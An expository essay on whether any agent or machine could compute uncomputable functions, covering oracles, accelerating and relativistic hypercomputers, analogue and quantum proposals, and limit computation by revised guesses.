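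This reasoning can seem to refute itself. The function whose value for n is one more than the nth listed function's value for n differs from every function on the list, yet this sentence appears to define it. However, the sentence relies on the idea of a text defining a function, and no exact language can express that idea about all of its own texts without contradiction. A richer language can express the idea and define the new function, but the same argument then produces a function that the richer language cannot define.

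Functions without definitions are poor candidates for a non-algorithmic ability. If someone tosses a coin forever and writes 1 for heads and 0 for tails, the resulting sequence will almost certainly be uncomputable, because computable sequences are so rare. But the tosser has no special ability, since there was no right answer to get before each toss. Crediting an agent with reliably right answers requires a standard for which answers are right, and a finite definition provides one. So the most intelligible claims about non-algorithmic abilities concern tasks that people can specify finitely, which is nearly the opposite of the short argument's conclusion.

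Counting does not show that a finite agent could perform only computable tasks, either. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, points out that people who work with finitely many symbols could compute only as many functions as fit on a numbered list, even with unlimited time and the help of advanced machines. This is correct, but the list could include uncomputable functions. Programs that consult an oracle for the halting problem are also finite texts, so the functions they compute would fit on such a list, and the halting function would be one of them.

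### Repairing the argument

To repair the argument, one has to say what it takes for an ability to amount to a procedure. Suppose that an agent's way of getting answers meets all of these conditions:

1. *Finite instructions.* A finite list of instructions, fixed in advance, determines what the agent does at every step.
2. *Finite content.* At every step the agent works with a finite amount of information, including the question, its notes and its own internal state.
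3. *Simple steps.* Each step is simple enough for a clerk to work out its result by rote.
4. *Finitely many steps.* The agent reaches each answer after a finite number of steps.

A Turing machine can then produce the same answers. It writes down all the information the agent starts with, then works out and records the result of each step until it reaches the answer. An agent whose abilities meet these conditions therefore computes only computable functions, however clever the instructions are.

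The argument depends heavily on the condition that steps be simple. If "simple" just meant "computable", the argument would be close to a tautology. Turing's analysis of the clerk gives the word some independent meaning. A step is simple if it depends only on a few symbols and the present state of mind, and changes only one symbol. On that reading, the argument is informative, and a non-algorithmic ability has to violate at least one of the conditions.

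Gödel's developing mind would violate the requirement that instructions be fixed in advance. An agent could violate the requirement that their content be finite if it had an infinite book with the answer to the nth question on page n. No finite summary would let a clerk write out the pages, although the phrase "the book of right answers to the halting problem" would describe them.

*Hyperloops Do Not Threaten the Notion of an Effective Procedure* (Button, 2009) considers a computer that could finish an endless loop and go on to the next instruction. Such a computer could use a short program to find out whether at least one whole number has a given property. The program would set a marker to 0 and test the numbers in turn. If one passed, it would change the marker to 1 and leave the loop. After the loop, it would report the marker. If the property of x is "a given program has halted by step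 x", the computer solves the halting problem. The text of the short program is finite, but carrying it out may take infinitely many steps.

Button argues that this would not be an effective procedure even if the user had to wait only a minute, because the number of steps matters, not how long they take. He also shows that instructions for ordinary steps do not determine what happens after infinitely many of them. Suppose a loop adds 1 to a counter on each round. The instruction gives the counter's value after any round from its value after the round before, but it gives no value for when the endless loop is over, because no last round comes before that moment. Anyone who programs or even imagines such a computation must add a separate rule for it. The omission is easy to overlook in the search program, where the marker changes at most once and it seems natural for it to keep its value.

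That leaves abilities whose steps are not simple. The instructions for such an ability can be as short as "give the question to the oracle and report its answer". They are finite, the agent handles finite information, and the answer comes after one step. All the difficulty is in that step, and the instructions don't explain how the oracle gets the answer.

Copeland builds a general theory of computation around this possibility. On his account, every computing machine contains black boxes that perform its basic operations, and has a way to carry out those operations in a planned order. He calls any finite set of instructions for a machine's basic operations an algorithm. An effective procedure is then an algorithm in which a clerk could perform every operation. In *Beyond the Universal Turing Machine*, Copeland and Sylvan likewise argue that the computations of Turing machines are not the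 only well-defined ones.

Most logicians use "algorithm" and "effective procedure" as synonyms, but Copeland distinguishes them with an example that does not depend on any hypothetical machine. A quantum computer's basic operations act on the states of physical particles, and a clerk with a pencil cannot perform them. Its programs are therefore algorithms but not effective procedures in his sense, even though quantum computers compute only computable functions. Machines and people do differ in what they can do in one step, but this leaves open whether any machine has a basic operation that takes it beyond the computable functions.

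### Why such an ability is hard to picture

We usually explain how someone does something by breaking it down into simpler steps. For example, a child divides 252 by 18 by estimating a digit, multiplying, subtracting and bringing down the next digit. If someone asks how the child multiplies, we can describe the times tables. The explanation is complete when the remaining steps are so simple that nobody needs to ask how the child does them.

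An explanation complete in this sense is a finite list of simple steps. If the steps also lead to every answer in finite time, the repaired argument applies, and the ability is computable. We therefore cannot explain a non-algorithmic ability the way we explain long division. Any attempt will either describe a computable ability instead or include at least one step as puzzling as the ability itself.

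Suppose, for example, that someone says an agent can see whether programs halt, and we ask how. If it looks for loops and patterns that grow in a regular way, it is using deciders, which people could write as programs, and no program made of them would cover every case. If we are told that it simply sees the answer, we have learned nothing about how. No other reply would help for long, however detailed, because each added detail either is a step that a clerk could follow or raises the same question again.

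Turing's 1939 paper contains the best-known example of leaving the step unexplained. He introduced the oracle in a single passage and declined to discuss its nature "apart from saying that it cannot be a machine". Scholars have long disputed what he meant. Copeland proposed in 1998 that the paper contains the idea of machines that could compute more than Turing machines. Cooper (2006), in *Definability as Hypercomputational Effect*, quotes Martin Davis's reply that Turing introduced these machines only to solve a technical problem about defining sets of numbers. The article *Alan Turing* also rejects Copeland's interpretation. It describes an oracle machine as only partly mechanical and the oracle as a mathematical tool for exploring what mechanical processes cannot do.

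Turing's own sentence supports Davis, but it shows less than it may seem to about whether oracles are possible. By "machine", Turing normally meant something that works by effective steps. An oracle for the halting problem cannot be a machine in that sense, because no effective steps solve the problem. This leaves open whether some physical object could do an oracle's job.

Mathematicians can reason about an oracle without an account of how it works. They ask which further problems one could solve with a given oracle, and have developed a large theory of the answers. Rapaport (2018), in *Comments on Bringsjord's "Logicist Remarks"*, observes that this theory is well understood and that its practitioners do not usually regard oracles as counterexamples to the Church–Turing thesis. So people can, in a clear sense, conceive of a non-algorithmic ability. They know what its possessor would answer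 in many cases, what else the possessor could work out from those answers, and which problems would still be unsolvable. But they cannot explain how the possessor gets the answers.

### Does failing to see how show that it is impossible?

Copeland thinks the difficulty comes largely from a narrow idea of mechanism. Logicians use "mechanical" to mean "effective", so asking whether a mechanism could go beyond effective procedures sounds like asking whether something mechanical could fail to be mechanical. The answer seems to be obviously no, although nothing about machines has been established. He is right that this usage has misled people. Turing did not explain in 1936 how his machine reads a square or moves along its tape, so an unexplained basic operation is not by itself an objection to an oracle.

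Turing could leave the reading of a symbol unexplained, however, because anyone can read a symbol on paper and engineers know many ways to build a device that does so. Nobody has explained an oracle in a way that physicists accept as workable. Allowing such a device under a wider concept of mechanism gives no reason to expect one.

The philosopher Carol Cleland questioned the concept of a procedure itself. She argued that what she called mundane procedures, such as recipes and directions, can be effective in the same sense as a Turing machine's instructions. They differ in that following them sets off causal processes in the world. A cake, for example, depends on the flour and the heat as well as on the recipe. Cleland concluded that mundane procedures might in principle yield the values of functions that no Turing machine can compute.

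Cleland says that Turing machines are abstract and so cannot cause anything. In *The Church-Turing Thesis and Effective Mundane Procedures*, Horsten and Roelants (1995) object that she cannot separate Turing machines so sharply from physical procedures. If abstract machines cannot act in the physical world, it is hard to see how a cake recipe could compute a function on numbers. Somebody has to measure something about the cake and decide what the measurement stands for.

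One could meet this objection by adding the measurement to the recipe: "prepare the nth sample, put it on the scale, and write 1 if the pointer moves right and 0 if it moves left". A person could follow these instructions without insight. If the laws of nature happened to make the pointer's movements match the halting function, the results would be uncomputable. But the scale would then be acting as an oracle, and the instructions would not determine the answers without it. The case would therefore not refute the Church–Turing thesis, which concerns a clerk with only paper and pencil. Cleland's argument still shows that a person could use a non-algorithmic process by following ordinary instructions, if nature provided the process.

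Another reason to distrust our imagination is that our language may limit it. Wolpert (2022) stresses how limited human language is, and therefore how limited human thought is, even with language to help it. He asks whether human mathematics is also deeply limited, since people ultimately formulate it in language. In a related essay, excerpted by the Santa Fe Institute, he suspects that his dog cannot imagine that its food comes in a can made from processed rocks, or that machines make the white lines in the sky. People may likewise be unable to imagine facts that a different kind of mind would find obvious. Wolpert suggests that contact with alien intelligence, or a computer able to investigate what its makers cannot comprehend, might offer a way past these limits.

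The comparison with the dog fits the halting problem only partly. A dog presumably cannot ask what the can is made of, whereas people can state the halting problem exactly, prove theorems about it and check many of the answers. If there are abilities that people cannot conceive of at all, solving the halting problem is not one of them. Wolpert's point does apply to our lack of an account of how an agent could solve it. Some unfamiliar kind of explanation might make a non-algorithmic ability intelligible without reducing it to simple steps, and our failure to think of one is weak evidence that none exists.

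Our failure to explain a non-algorithmic ability is especially weak evidence that none exists, because we would fail whether or not such abilities existed. The repaired argument guarantees that breaking an ability into simple steps will never explain a non-algorithmic one, so philosophers who tried this would get nowhere even if an agent with the ability were sitting in the next room. For the same reason, the difficulty is not a sign that something deep and real lies beyond our understanding.

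The lack of an explanation does not make the idea incoherent either. Explanations in physics also end, in laws that describe how things behave without giving a mechanism. Newton stated how strongly bodies attract each other but not how they do it, and people were right to accept his law because it fitted what they observed. An oracle could in principle be a basic fact like this. Cooper cites the mathematician Philip Welch's remark that proving hypercomputation logically impossible may be like proving that fairies are, which is very hard to do convincingly. But the lack of such a proof gives us little reason to believe in either.

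Those who think that non-algorithmic abilities are impossible therefore need a premise about the world, and Fox takes his from physics. He is confident that no machine, however intelligent, could compute an uncomputable function. As far as anyone knows, everything obeys quantum mechanics. A quantum computer can simulate any quantum system, and an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer, though it may need exponentially more time. If all this is right, no physical process computes more than a Turing machine can, and greater intelligence could only make the computation faster. Fox also quotes Douglas Hofstadter and Daniel Dennett's argument against appealing to anything non-physical. If a supposedly non-physical event affected physical ones, scientists would conclude that they had discovered a new kind of physical event.

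This is a better argument than any appeal to what people can imagine, but it is only as secure as its physical premises. Fox acknowledges that the laws of physics are not yet fully known and may never be. His argument would fail if some undiscovered law produced behaviour that no computer could simulate.

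## What would a machine need in order to compute the uncomputable?

An undiscovered law of physics could undermine Fox's argument, but it would give someone a non-algorithmic ability only if a machine could exploit it. Mathematicians and physicists have described many machines that would compute uncomputable functions, and every design that works on paper includes something infinite. *On the Possibilities of Hypercomputing Supertasks* (2025, first published in 2011) lists infinite memory, infinitely many steps, infinitely small parts, infinitely fast signals and infinitely precise measurements among the requirements of proposed machines. Because the designs rely on different infinities, they face different physical obstacles.

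### Supplying the answers in advance

The most direct way to make a machine solve the halting problem is to write the answers on its tape. In *Hypercomputation* (2002), Toby Ord describes a Turing machine that starts with an infinite list of symbols on its odd-numbered squares and does its working on the even ones. If the nth symbol is 1 when the nth program halts and 0 when it never does, the machine only has to count to the right square and copy the symbol. It uses a finite part of the tape for each question, and the tape serves as an oracle.

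An ordinary Turing machine's tape is unlimited, but an operator can extend it with blank paper whenever the machine runs out. If the tape has to list the values of an uncomputable function, no effective procedure can produce the symbols for each new piece. Copeland and Sylvan's "coupled" machine receives its symbols one at a time through an input channel, so it is finite at every moment, but something outside it must keep sending the correct symbols forever.

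A machine can determine which programs up to a given length halt using far less information than a full list of answers. Consider all the programs of at most n bits that take no input. There are 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2 of them, so the number that halt has at most n + 1 binary digits. For n = 10, there are 2,046 programs, and the number that halt fits in 11 bits. Suppose the machine is told that exactly 1,300 of them halt. It can run all 2,046 in rotation, one step of each at a time, and cross off each program that halts. Once it has crossed off 1,300, the other 746 must run forever.

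In complexity theory, *advice* is extra text that depends on the length of the question but not on the question itself. For the halting problem, the advice can be the number of programs of up to n bits that halt. No program can produce this count for every n, because it could then be used to solve the halting problem. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin packed the advice for all lengths into a single number, Ω, which is the probability that a program halts when its bits are chosen by fair coin tosses. (The definition requires a programming language in which no complete program is the beginning of another.) The first n binary digits of Ω are enough to determine which programs of up to n bits halt.

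Advice reduces the information the machine needs but not the time it takes. The machine must still run until the slowest halting program finishes, and no computable function of n bounds that time, for the same reason that none bounds the busy beaver function.

Nature might provide the digits of Ω. Ord considers a rod of uncomputable length. If it were Ω metres long, measuring it would yield at most 116 binary digits, because according to current physics nobody can measure a distance more finely than the Planck length, about 10⁻³⁵ metres. Those digits would be extraordinarily useful to anyone with enough time to use them, but any finite table of digits is computable. Reading digits from a light that flashed on and off in the right pattern would require no such precision. Ord points out that such a light would not contradict current theories, though no theory predicts one.

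He sees more hope in a natural quantity that grows very fast. Its values would not have to encode anything. If they were always at least as large as those of the busy beaver function S, a computer could use them to decide how long to run each program before concluding that it never halts. But the sixth value would already have to be at least S(6), which is far larger than any count of particles or of seconds since the Big Bang.

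### Neural networks with endless digits

In the 1990s the computer scientists Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag studied a machine that looks much less like an oracle. The machine is a network of units, each holding a number between 0 and 1. At each step, every unit multiplies the numbers in the other units by fixed *weights*, adds the results and a constant, and stores the total as its new number. A total below 0 becomes 0, and a total above 1 becomes 1.

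A single unit can hold a whole string of bits, for example as a fraction in base 4 with the digit 1 for each 0 and the digit 3 for each 1. The string 101 becomes 0.313 in base 4, which is 55/64. To read the first bit, the network multiplies by 4 and subtracts 2. This gives 1.4375, which the cut-off turns into 1. If the first bit were 0, the result would be negative and the cut-off would turn it into 0. To remove the first bit, the network multiplies 55/64 by 4 and subtracts 3, which leaves 7/16, or 0.13 in base 4, the code for 01. Two such units can hold the parts of a tape to the left and right of a Turing machine's position, so a fixed network can simulate any Turing machine.

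If all the weights are ratios of whole numbers, the network computes only computable functions, because an ordinary computer can do the same arithmetic exactly. If the weights can be any real numbers, the designer can choose one whose endless digits encode the answers to the halting problem, and the network can unpack them one by one in the way just described. With suitable weights and enough time, such networks can answer any family of yes-or-no questions about finite texts. If their running time is limited to some fixed power of the question's length, they can answer exactly the questions that ordinary programs can answer under the same kind of limit when given advice whose length is also limited in this way.

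Siegelmann's *Neural and Super-Turing Computing* (2003) presents this as a natural model of neural computing that gives rise to hypercomputation. *Super-Turing Computation*, a page from her research group at UMass Amherst, states that the model can solve the halting problem. Martin Davis objected that the model produces uncomputable answers only because somebody put them into the weights. His *Precision and Turing-computability* (2002), a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, disputes the subtitle of Siegelmann's book, *Beyond the Turing Limit*. It also quotes a defence by the computer scientist José Félix Costa, who replies that the inputs are finite and ordinary, that the interesting result is the exact match with programs that take advice, and that he does not claim anyone could build the machine.

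Both are right, because Costa is defending a theorem and Davis is attacking the suggestion that the theorem describes a way to get uncomputable answers. The network can unpack the digits of a weight, but that doesn't explain how the weight came to have those digits. A connection in a brain might well have an uncomputable strength, since almost all real numbers are uncomputable, but an arbitrary uncomputable number is very unlikely to encode the answers to anything.

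Noise is a further problem. Storing 100 bits in one unit requires an accuracy of about 4⁻¹⁰⁰, or 6 × 10⁻⁶¹, so the slightest disturbance would destroy them. In 1998 Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen proved that, under realistic kinds of noise, these networks can do no more than a device with a fixed, finite number of configurations. A year later Maass and Sontag showed that with common kinds of noise, such as bell-curve noise, a network's answer can reliably depend only on a limited number of its most recent inputs. Noise therefore removes both the power that came from real weights and the ability to imitate every Turing machine. Ordinary digital computers avoid this problem by storing only one bit in each component.

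### Finishing infinitely many steps

Other designs contain no stored answers at all. In the early twentieth century Bertrand Russell, Ralph Blake and Hermann Weyl independently imagined a process that takes half as long over each step as over the one before. If the first step takes one minute, k steps take

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/2ᵏ⁻¹ = 2 − 1/2ᵏ⁻¹ minutes.

If a machine takes one minute for its first step, and each later step takes half as long as the one before, then any finite number of steps takes less than two minutes in total. After two minutes, the machine has therefore completed infinitely many steps. A Turing machine that works like this is called an accelerating machine, or Zeus machine.

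Such a machine could finish the endless search that Button considers, using a special square as the marker. It simulates a program and changes the square from 0 to 1 if the program halts, and the user reads the square after two minutes. The rule table is short and ordinary. Turing's definition does not specify how long a step takes, so this counts as a Turing machine, although the user reads its result in an unusual way.

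The physicist Karl Svozil argued that the standard halting proof rules out such a machine. Ord answers that the proof shows only that a class of machines cannot decide its own halting problem, so it does not rule out an oracle either.

A better logical objection is that, as with the endless loops discussed earlier, the rules may not determine what comes after infinitely many steps. The philosopher James Thomson made this point in 1954 by asking whether a lamp would be on or off after one minute if it was off at first, then switched on after half a minute, off after three quarters, on after seven eighths, and so on. Button sides with Paul Benacerraf, who replied that Thomson's description covers only the time before the minute is up, so it is consistent with either answer. The squares that a Zeus machine uses for its working can switch back and forth like the lamp.

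Joel Hamkins and Andy Lewis removed the ambiguity in 2000 with their *infinite time Turing machine*. After infinitely many steps, the machine enters a special state, returns to the first square and carries on. A square whose symbol has stopped changing keeps that symbol, and a square that has changed between 0 and 1 infinitely often gets 1. This rule would let the machine settle a famous unsolved problem, whether there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. The machine searches for these pairs, and each time it finds one, it changes a square from 0 to 1 and back again. After infinitely many steps, the square holds 1 if there are infinitely many pairs and 0 if there are not.

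Carl (2013), in *Towards a Church-Turing-Thesis for Infinitary Computations*, asks whether definitions like this capture a natural idea or are arbitrary. He describes an idealised agent who follows finite instructions through infinite stretches of time and remembers all earlier work, and proves that it computes the same things as another mathematician's machine of quite different design. Similar agreement between definitions supports the Church–Turing thesis. Carl's result suggests that people have a fairly definite idea of what an agent could do with infinite time, but it gives no reason to think that any agent has infinite time.

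Physics gives reasons to think that no machine could accelerate in this way. If the squares are a centimetre apart and the first step takes a second, the machine would have to move faster than light by the 36th step. The 145th step would be shorter than the Planck time, about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, and no established theory describes events that brief. The mathematician Brian Davies avoided the speed limit by designing a series of machines, each of which builds a smaller and faster one. His design works in a Newtonian world where matter is infinitely divisible, but real matter consists of atoms.

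### Slowing down the user

General relativity offers a more serious possibility, because it allows time to pass at different rates for different observers. A computer could run forever at an ordinary speed while its user sees the whole computation in a finite time. Physicists call space-times in which this is possible *Malament–Hogarth* space-times, after David Malament and Mark Hogarth. According to Einstein's equations, the space-time around an ideal rotating black hole is one of them. *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity* (Borsten and Kim, 2026) describes how someone would use it.

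1. A computer stays outside the black hole and simulates a program. It will send a flash of light into the hole if the program halts.
2. The user falls through the outer horizon, from which nothing can return.
3. A rotating black hole also has an inner horizon, which the user reaches after a finite time by his own watch. By then, light from any moment in the endless future of the outside world could have reached him.
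4. If he has seen the flash, the program halts. If he reaches the inner horizon without seeing it, the program never halts.

The computer works at an ordinary speed and needs no infinitely small parts. But Borsten and Kim argue that quantum effects defeat the scheme. Black holes slowly evaporate, and one as heavy as the Sun would last for about 10⁶⁷ years, which is still finite. Surrounding the hole with radiation of the same temperature could sustain it, because it would absorb as much as it loses. But the computer would then sit in that radiation forever. At any moment, the chance of meeting a particle energetic enough to destroy it would be tiny but never zero, so sooner or later the computer would be destroyed. Its expected lifetime increases exponentially with the energy it can withstand but remains finite. Engineers who kept adding spare computers might do better, but they would need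 an ever-growing supply of matter.

The user is also in danger, because light falling in behind him gains more and more energy as he nears the inner horizon. Calculations suggest that the smallest disturbance makes the geometry break down there, and a proposed principle of quantum gravity implies that nothing can cross it. This is a particular problem when the computation never halts, because the user can be sure of that only at the inner horizon, once signals from the whole of the outside future have had a chance to reach him.

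Memory would be a problem even if the black hole were harmless. An ordinary computer can already determine whether any program that uses a fixed amount of memory halts, so the relativistic scheme adds something only for programs whose memory use grows without limit. To run them, the computer outside the black hole would need unlimited matter or space as well as unlimited time.

Borsten and Kim also derive a general limit on buying time through relativity. In empty space, a user can gain time on a computer by accelerating away at great speed and returning, but an accelerating observer feels a faint heat, the Unruh effect. If α is the computer's running time divided by the user's time τ, and the user can survive a temperature T, then

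ln α ≤ πTτ

in units in which the speed of light and the constants of Planck and Boltzmann equal 1. They find similar limits in several other space-times. The limit is extremely generous. At room temperature it would allow α to reach about e to the power of 10¹⁴ after one second, if the user could also survive an acceleration around 10²² times that of gravity on Earth. So the result leaves room for absurdly large gains in speed and excludes only infinite ones, which are the only ones that would help with the halting problem.

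Their case is strong but not final. It relies partly on unproved conjectures about quantum gravity, for example to exclude black holes that stop evaporating and leave a permanent remnant. It also applies only to users with bodies, because they set aside the possibility of turning a user into pure information and sending it as light, for which no time passes.

### Waves with uncomputable heights

A machine would not need a strange space-time if a familiar law of nature turned computable starting conditions into uncomputable results. In 1981 the mathematicians Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards proved that the wave equation, which describes sound and light, can do this. They constructed a starting wave whose height a program can calculate at any point to any desired accuracy. One unit of time later, the wave still has a definite height everywhere, which varies continuously from point to point,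 but no program can calculate that height.

The reason is that waves can focus. When a spherical ripple converges on its centre, the height it produces there depends on both the ripple's initial height and its steepness. An extremely low ripple can still be steep if it is narrow enough.

In a sketch of the construction, each program on a numbered list has its own point in space, surrounded by a thin shell. If the nth program halts after k steps, the starting wave has a ripple in the nth shell. This ripple is only 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺ⁿ⁾ high, but it is steep enough to focus to a height of about 2⁻ⁿ at the centre. If the program never halts, its shell has no ripple. Calculating the starting wave to a given accuracy requires running only finitely many programs for a limited number of steps, because any other ripples are too low to matter. But after the ripples have focused, the height at the nth point shows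 whether the nth program ever halts.

Nobody could use this to solve the halting problem. Any real apparatus makes waves with limited accuracy, so it would leave out all ripples below some height. The builders would also need to know when a particular program halts in order to include its ripple, which is Gandy's difficulty with analogue machines. Reading the result for the nth program requires an accuracy of about 2⁻ⁿ, which is achievable only for the first few programs.

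The result also depends on what counts as knowing the starting wave. Pour-El and Richards showed that the later wave is computable if closeness between waves means having nearly the same energy, not just nearly the same height. In 2002 Klaus Weihrauch and Ning Zhong proved that it is also computable if a program can calculate the slopes of the starting wave as well as its heights. They concluded that Pour-El and Richards's theorem probably does not help anyone build a wave computer that beats a Turing machine. But the theorem does show that a computable law can lead from computable data to uncomputable results.

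### Quantum computers and random bits

Quantum computers are probably faster than ordinary computers at some tasks, but they can't compute any function that an ordinary computer can't. The state of n *qubits*, the quantum counterparts of bits, is described by a list of 2ⁿ complex numbers. Each operation multiplies and adds these numbers in a prescribed way, and an ordinary computer can do the same arithmetic to any desired accuracy. The simulation soon becomes impractical, since the list for 50 qubits has about 10¹⁵ entries, but with enough time and memory it always gives the result.

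Grabowska and Gunia (2024), in *On quantum computing for artificial superintelligence*, use this point to reject the idea that quantum hardware could carry an artificial intelligence past the limits of computability. They also address the argument that a qubit holds infinite information because the numbers describing it can have endless digits. Alexander Holevo proved in 1973 that nobody can extract more than n bits from n qubits, so those digits are as inaccessible as those of a rod. They are less careful when they write that, before Peter Shor's quantum algorithm of 1994, no machine could factorise whole numbers in finite time. Trying every possible divisor has always worked, though it takes far too long for large numbers. Shor's algorithm would make the task fast.

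Some quantum proposals try to get round this by using systems with infinitely many basic states. Tien Kieu proposed a way to find out whether a polynomial equation, such as x² = 2y² + 1, has a solution in whole numbers. (This one does, with x = 3 and y = 2.) No program can decide this for all polynomial equations. Kieu imagines a physical system with one basic state for each choice of x and y, and an energy equal to the square of the difference between the two sides. The lowest possible energy is then zero if the equation has a solution and more than zero if it has none. The operator starts with a different system, whose lowest-energy state is easy to prepare, and gradually changes it into the desired one. According to quantum mechanics, if the change is slow enough, the system will very likely end in its lowest-energy state, which the operator can then measure.

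Syropoulos (2008), in *Some Thoughts on Hypercomputation*, presents Kieu's method as one that works in principle and requires no new physics. He reports Warren Smith's claim to have refuted it, and he accepts Kieu's reply. The method requires the process to run slowly enough. If a program could calculate a safe duration for each equation, an ordinary computer could apparently simulate the process for that long and solve the problem, which is impossible. So the operator needs either a duration that no program can calculate or a reliable way to tell when the process has gone slowly enough, and the dispute about the method is largely about whether Kieu has either.

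*Transcending the Limits of Turing Computability* (Adamyan, Calude and Pavlov, 2003) describes a quantum "device" that gets its power from acting on infinitely many components in a single test. The paper puts "device" in quotation marks because it is a mathematical construction. The idea comes from a puzzle in which a merchant has ten stacks of 1-gram coins, but one stack may consist of false coins weighing 1.01 grams. He can find it with a single weighing by taking one coin from the first stack, two from the second and so on, because the excess weight reveals the number of the stack. In the paper's infinite version, there is one stack for each step of a program, and its coins are false only if the program halts at that step. The device tests all the stacks at once and clicks if there is a false coin. If it has not clicked after a time that can be calculated in advance, the program probably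 never halts.

Ord describes a machine that would almost certainly produce an uncomputable sequence through randomness alone. It watches unstable particles one at a time, each for long enough to have an even chance of decaying, and records whether it decays, which is like tossing a coin endlessly. However, Ord calls this process unharnessable, because nobody can use it to compute a function that they have defined beforehand.

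Random bits don't let a machine compute any function that an ordinary machine can't. Suppose a machine tosses fair coins as it works and, for every input, gives the right answer with probability greater than one half. An ordinary machine can find the same answers by following every possible sequence of tosses. Whenever the coin-tossing machine would stop after k tosses, the ordinary machine adds 2⁻ᵏ, the probability of that sequence, to a running total for the answer given. Only the right answer's total can pass one half, and eventually it does, so the ordinary machine outputs that answer as soon as its total passes one half.

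This argument works only if the coins have computable odds. If a coin's chance of landing heads were an uncomputable number, a machine could toss the coin repeatedly to estimate that number ever more accurately, and so read off its digits. But the coin's bias would then have to contain an infinite amount of information, and such a coin would be no easier to obtain than the rod.

### Davis and the defenders of hypercomputation

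In *Why there is no such discipline as hypercomputation*, Davis argued that anyone who wants an uncomputable result from a machine must first put something uncomputable into it. He added that no finite amount of output can distinguish an uncomputable sequence from a computable one. Grabowska and Gunia report that Davis (2004), in *The Myth of Hypercomputation*, also complained that proposals for hypercomputation assume infinite resources, often without acknowledgment.

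Answer tapes, real weights and rods do not explain how to compute the uncomputable, because the answers have to be put in beforehand. This objection does not apply to the Zeus machine or the computer outside the black hole, since their rule tables are finite and ordinary and nobody has to know any answers in advance. Davis has to rely on his objection about infinite resources to reject those designs, and that objection is a claim about physics that needs physical evidence.

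Ord thinks that people have accepted the limits of Turing machines as limits of nature on remarkably weak evidence. He compares this to geometry before the nineteenth century, when almost everyone assumed that space had to obey Euclid's axioms. Mathematicians then developed alternatives, which Einstein later used. Davis (2004), in *reply to Toby Ord re hypercomputation*, quotes a March 2004 mailing-list debate in which Ord separated the mathematical study of machines that exceed these limits from the question of whether anyone could build one. Ord said that the mathematics is no less sound than the rest of computability theory and that the physical question is open.

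Davis conceded much of this. He agreed that some unknown physical process might allow people to compute the uncomputable, but he thought it was unclear what that would even mean (quoted in Ord 2004, *reply to Toby Ord re hypercomputation*). In his 1958 textbook, he had similarly asked how we could ever exclude the possibility that someone, perhaps an extraterrestrial visitor, will present us with an oracle. He added that there are "fairly convincing reasons for believing that this will never happen" (quoted in Sicard-Ramírez 2024, *Hypercomputation*).

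Copeland's case for a wider notion of computation does not settle this disagreement, because someone would still have to find the black boxes from which to build the machine. But Davis's demand for finite resources also needs some care. Chow (2004), in *The Myth of Hypercomputation*, agrees with most of Davis's criticisms but observes that "finite" is subtler in physics than it looks. Even counting the marbles in a jar relies on physical assumptions, such as that we can control the jar's surroundings well enough.

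The physical evidence has become more specific since that debate. Ord was right that failing to invent a machine is poor evidence that none is possible. But the detailed designs run into limits on measurement, memory and the lifetime of black holes, and this is better evidence because most of those limits came from physicists who were not trying to protect Turing's result. *Provability vs. Execution* (2025) correctly reports that nobody has shown any proposed hypercomputer to be physically possible, but it attributes this to the Church–Turing thesis, which has no bearing on it. Because the objections are to particular designs, *On the Possibilities of Hypercomputing Supertasks* recommends staying agnostic about whether somebody might invent a more ingenious one.

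Syropoulos goes much further than Ord and argues that the Church–Turing thesis cannot be true. One of his examples is Fermat's last theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. A machine checking every case would never finish, yet Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in 1995, so Syropoulos wrongly concludes that Wiles computed something uncomputable. The theorem is a single statement, and a program that prints "true" gives the right answer. A program also doesn't have to check every case. It can search through formal proofs instead, and it would eventually find any proof that mathematicians can write out formally.

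Syropoulos gives a better example, which he calls trial-and-error machines. They print one answer after another, and the last one is correct. Anyone can build one, because it is an ordinary computer whose user accepts an answer that may still change.

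## Can an ordinary machine reach uncomputable answers by revising its guesses?

Trial-and-error machines go back to two papers in the March 1965 issue of *The Journal of Symbolic Logic*. Gold (1965), in *Limiting recursion*, described programs that produce an endless series of guesses. He counted a problem as "solved in the limit" if, after some point, every guess is the same correct answer. Putnam (1965), in *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, modified ordinary decision procedures by letting them revise their answers any finite number of times, without requiring that anyone can tell which revision is the last. Logicians call this *limit computation*.

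### Revising an answer

A limit computation for the halting problem needs only three instructions:

1. Write "never halts".
2. Run the given program on the given input.
3. If it halts, cross out the answer and write "halts".

The answer on the page is eventually right for every program and input. If the program runs forever, the answer is right from the start, and if the program halts, step 3 corrects it.

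A user who sees "halts" knows the answer is final because the run is over, but waiting can never confirm that "never halts" is final. If the method could always signal when it had finished revising, it would be an ordinary program that solves the halting problem, which is impossible.

The busy beaver function S is also limit-computable. A machine can find S(n) in the limit by running all the n-state machines in rotation and noting the longest run that has ended so far. The note changes only when a machine halts, and there are finitely many machines, so it eventually reaches the right value and stays there. Nothing signals that the value is final. The record from 1989 was already the right value of S(5), but nobody knew this until it was proved in 2024.

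Some questions need more revisions. Suppose the machine must say whether an even number of the programs on a list will halt. It starts with "yes", since none has halted yet, and switches its answer each time one does. A list of ten programs may need ten revisions. Putnam also showed that if one fixed limit on revisions has to cover every input, a machine can answer only questions built with "and", "or" and "not" from a fixed number of questions like "does this program halt?". Such a machine can't answer the question about even numbers, because longer lists can force more revisions.

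### Two levels of uncomputable questions

Kleene sorted questions about whole numbers into an *arithmetical hierarchy*. A question's level depends on how often it switches between "there is" and "for every" before it gets to a test that a program can finish. Ord gives the example of testing whether a program halts within t steps. The first two levels each contain two forms of question:

| Form | Pattern | Example |
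|---|---|---|
| Σ₁ | Is there a number a that passes the test? | Does this program ever halt? |
| Π₁ | Does every number a pass the test? | Does this program run forever? |
| Σ₂ | Is there an a that passes the test with every b? | Does this program print only finitely many 1s? |
| Π₂ | For every a, is there a b that passes the test with it? | Does this program halt on every input? |

Putnam proved that limit computation can answer exactly those families of yes-or-no questions that have both a Σ₂ form and a Π₂ form. The halting problem is one of them. Adding a redundant "for every" after the "there exists" in its Σ₁ form gives a Σ₂ form, and adding it before gives a Π₂ form.

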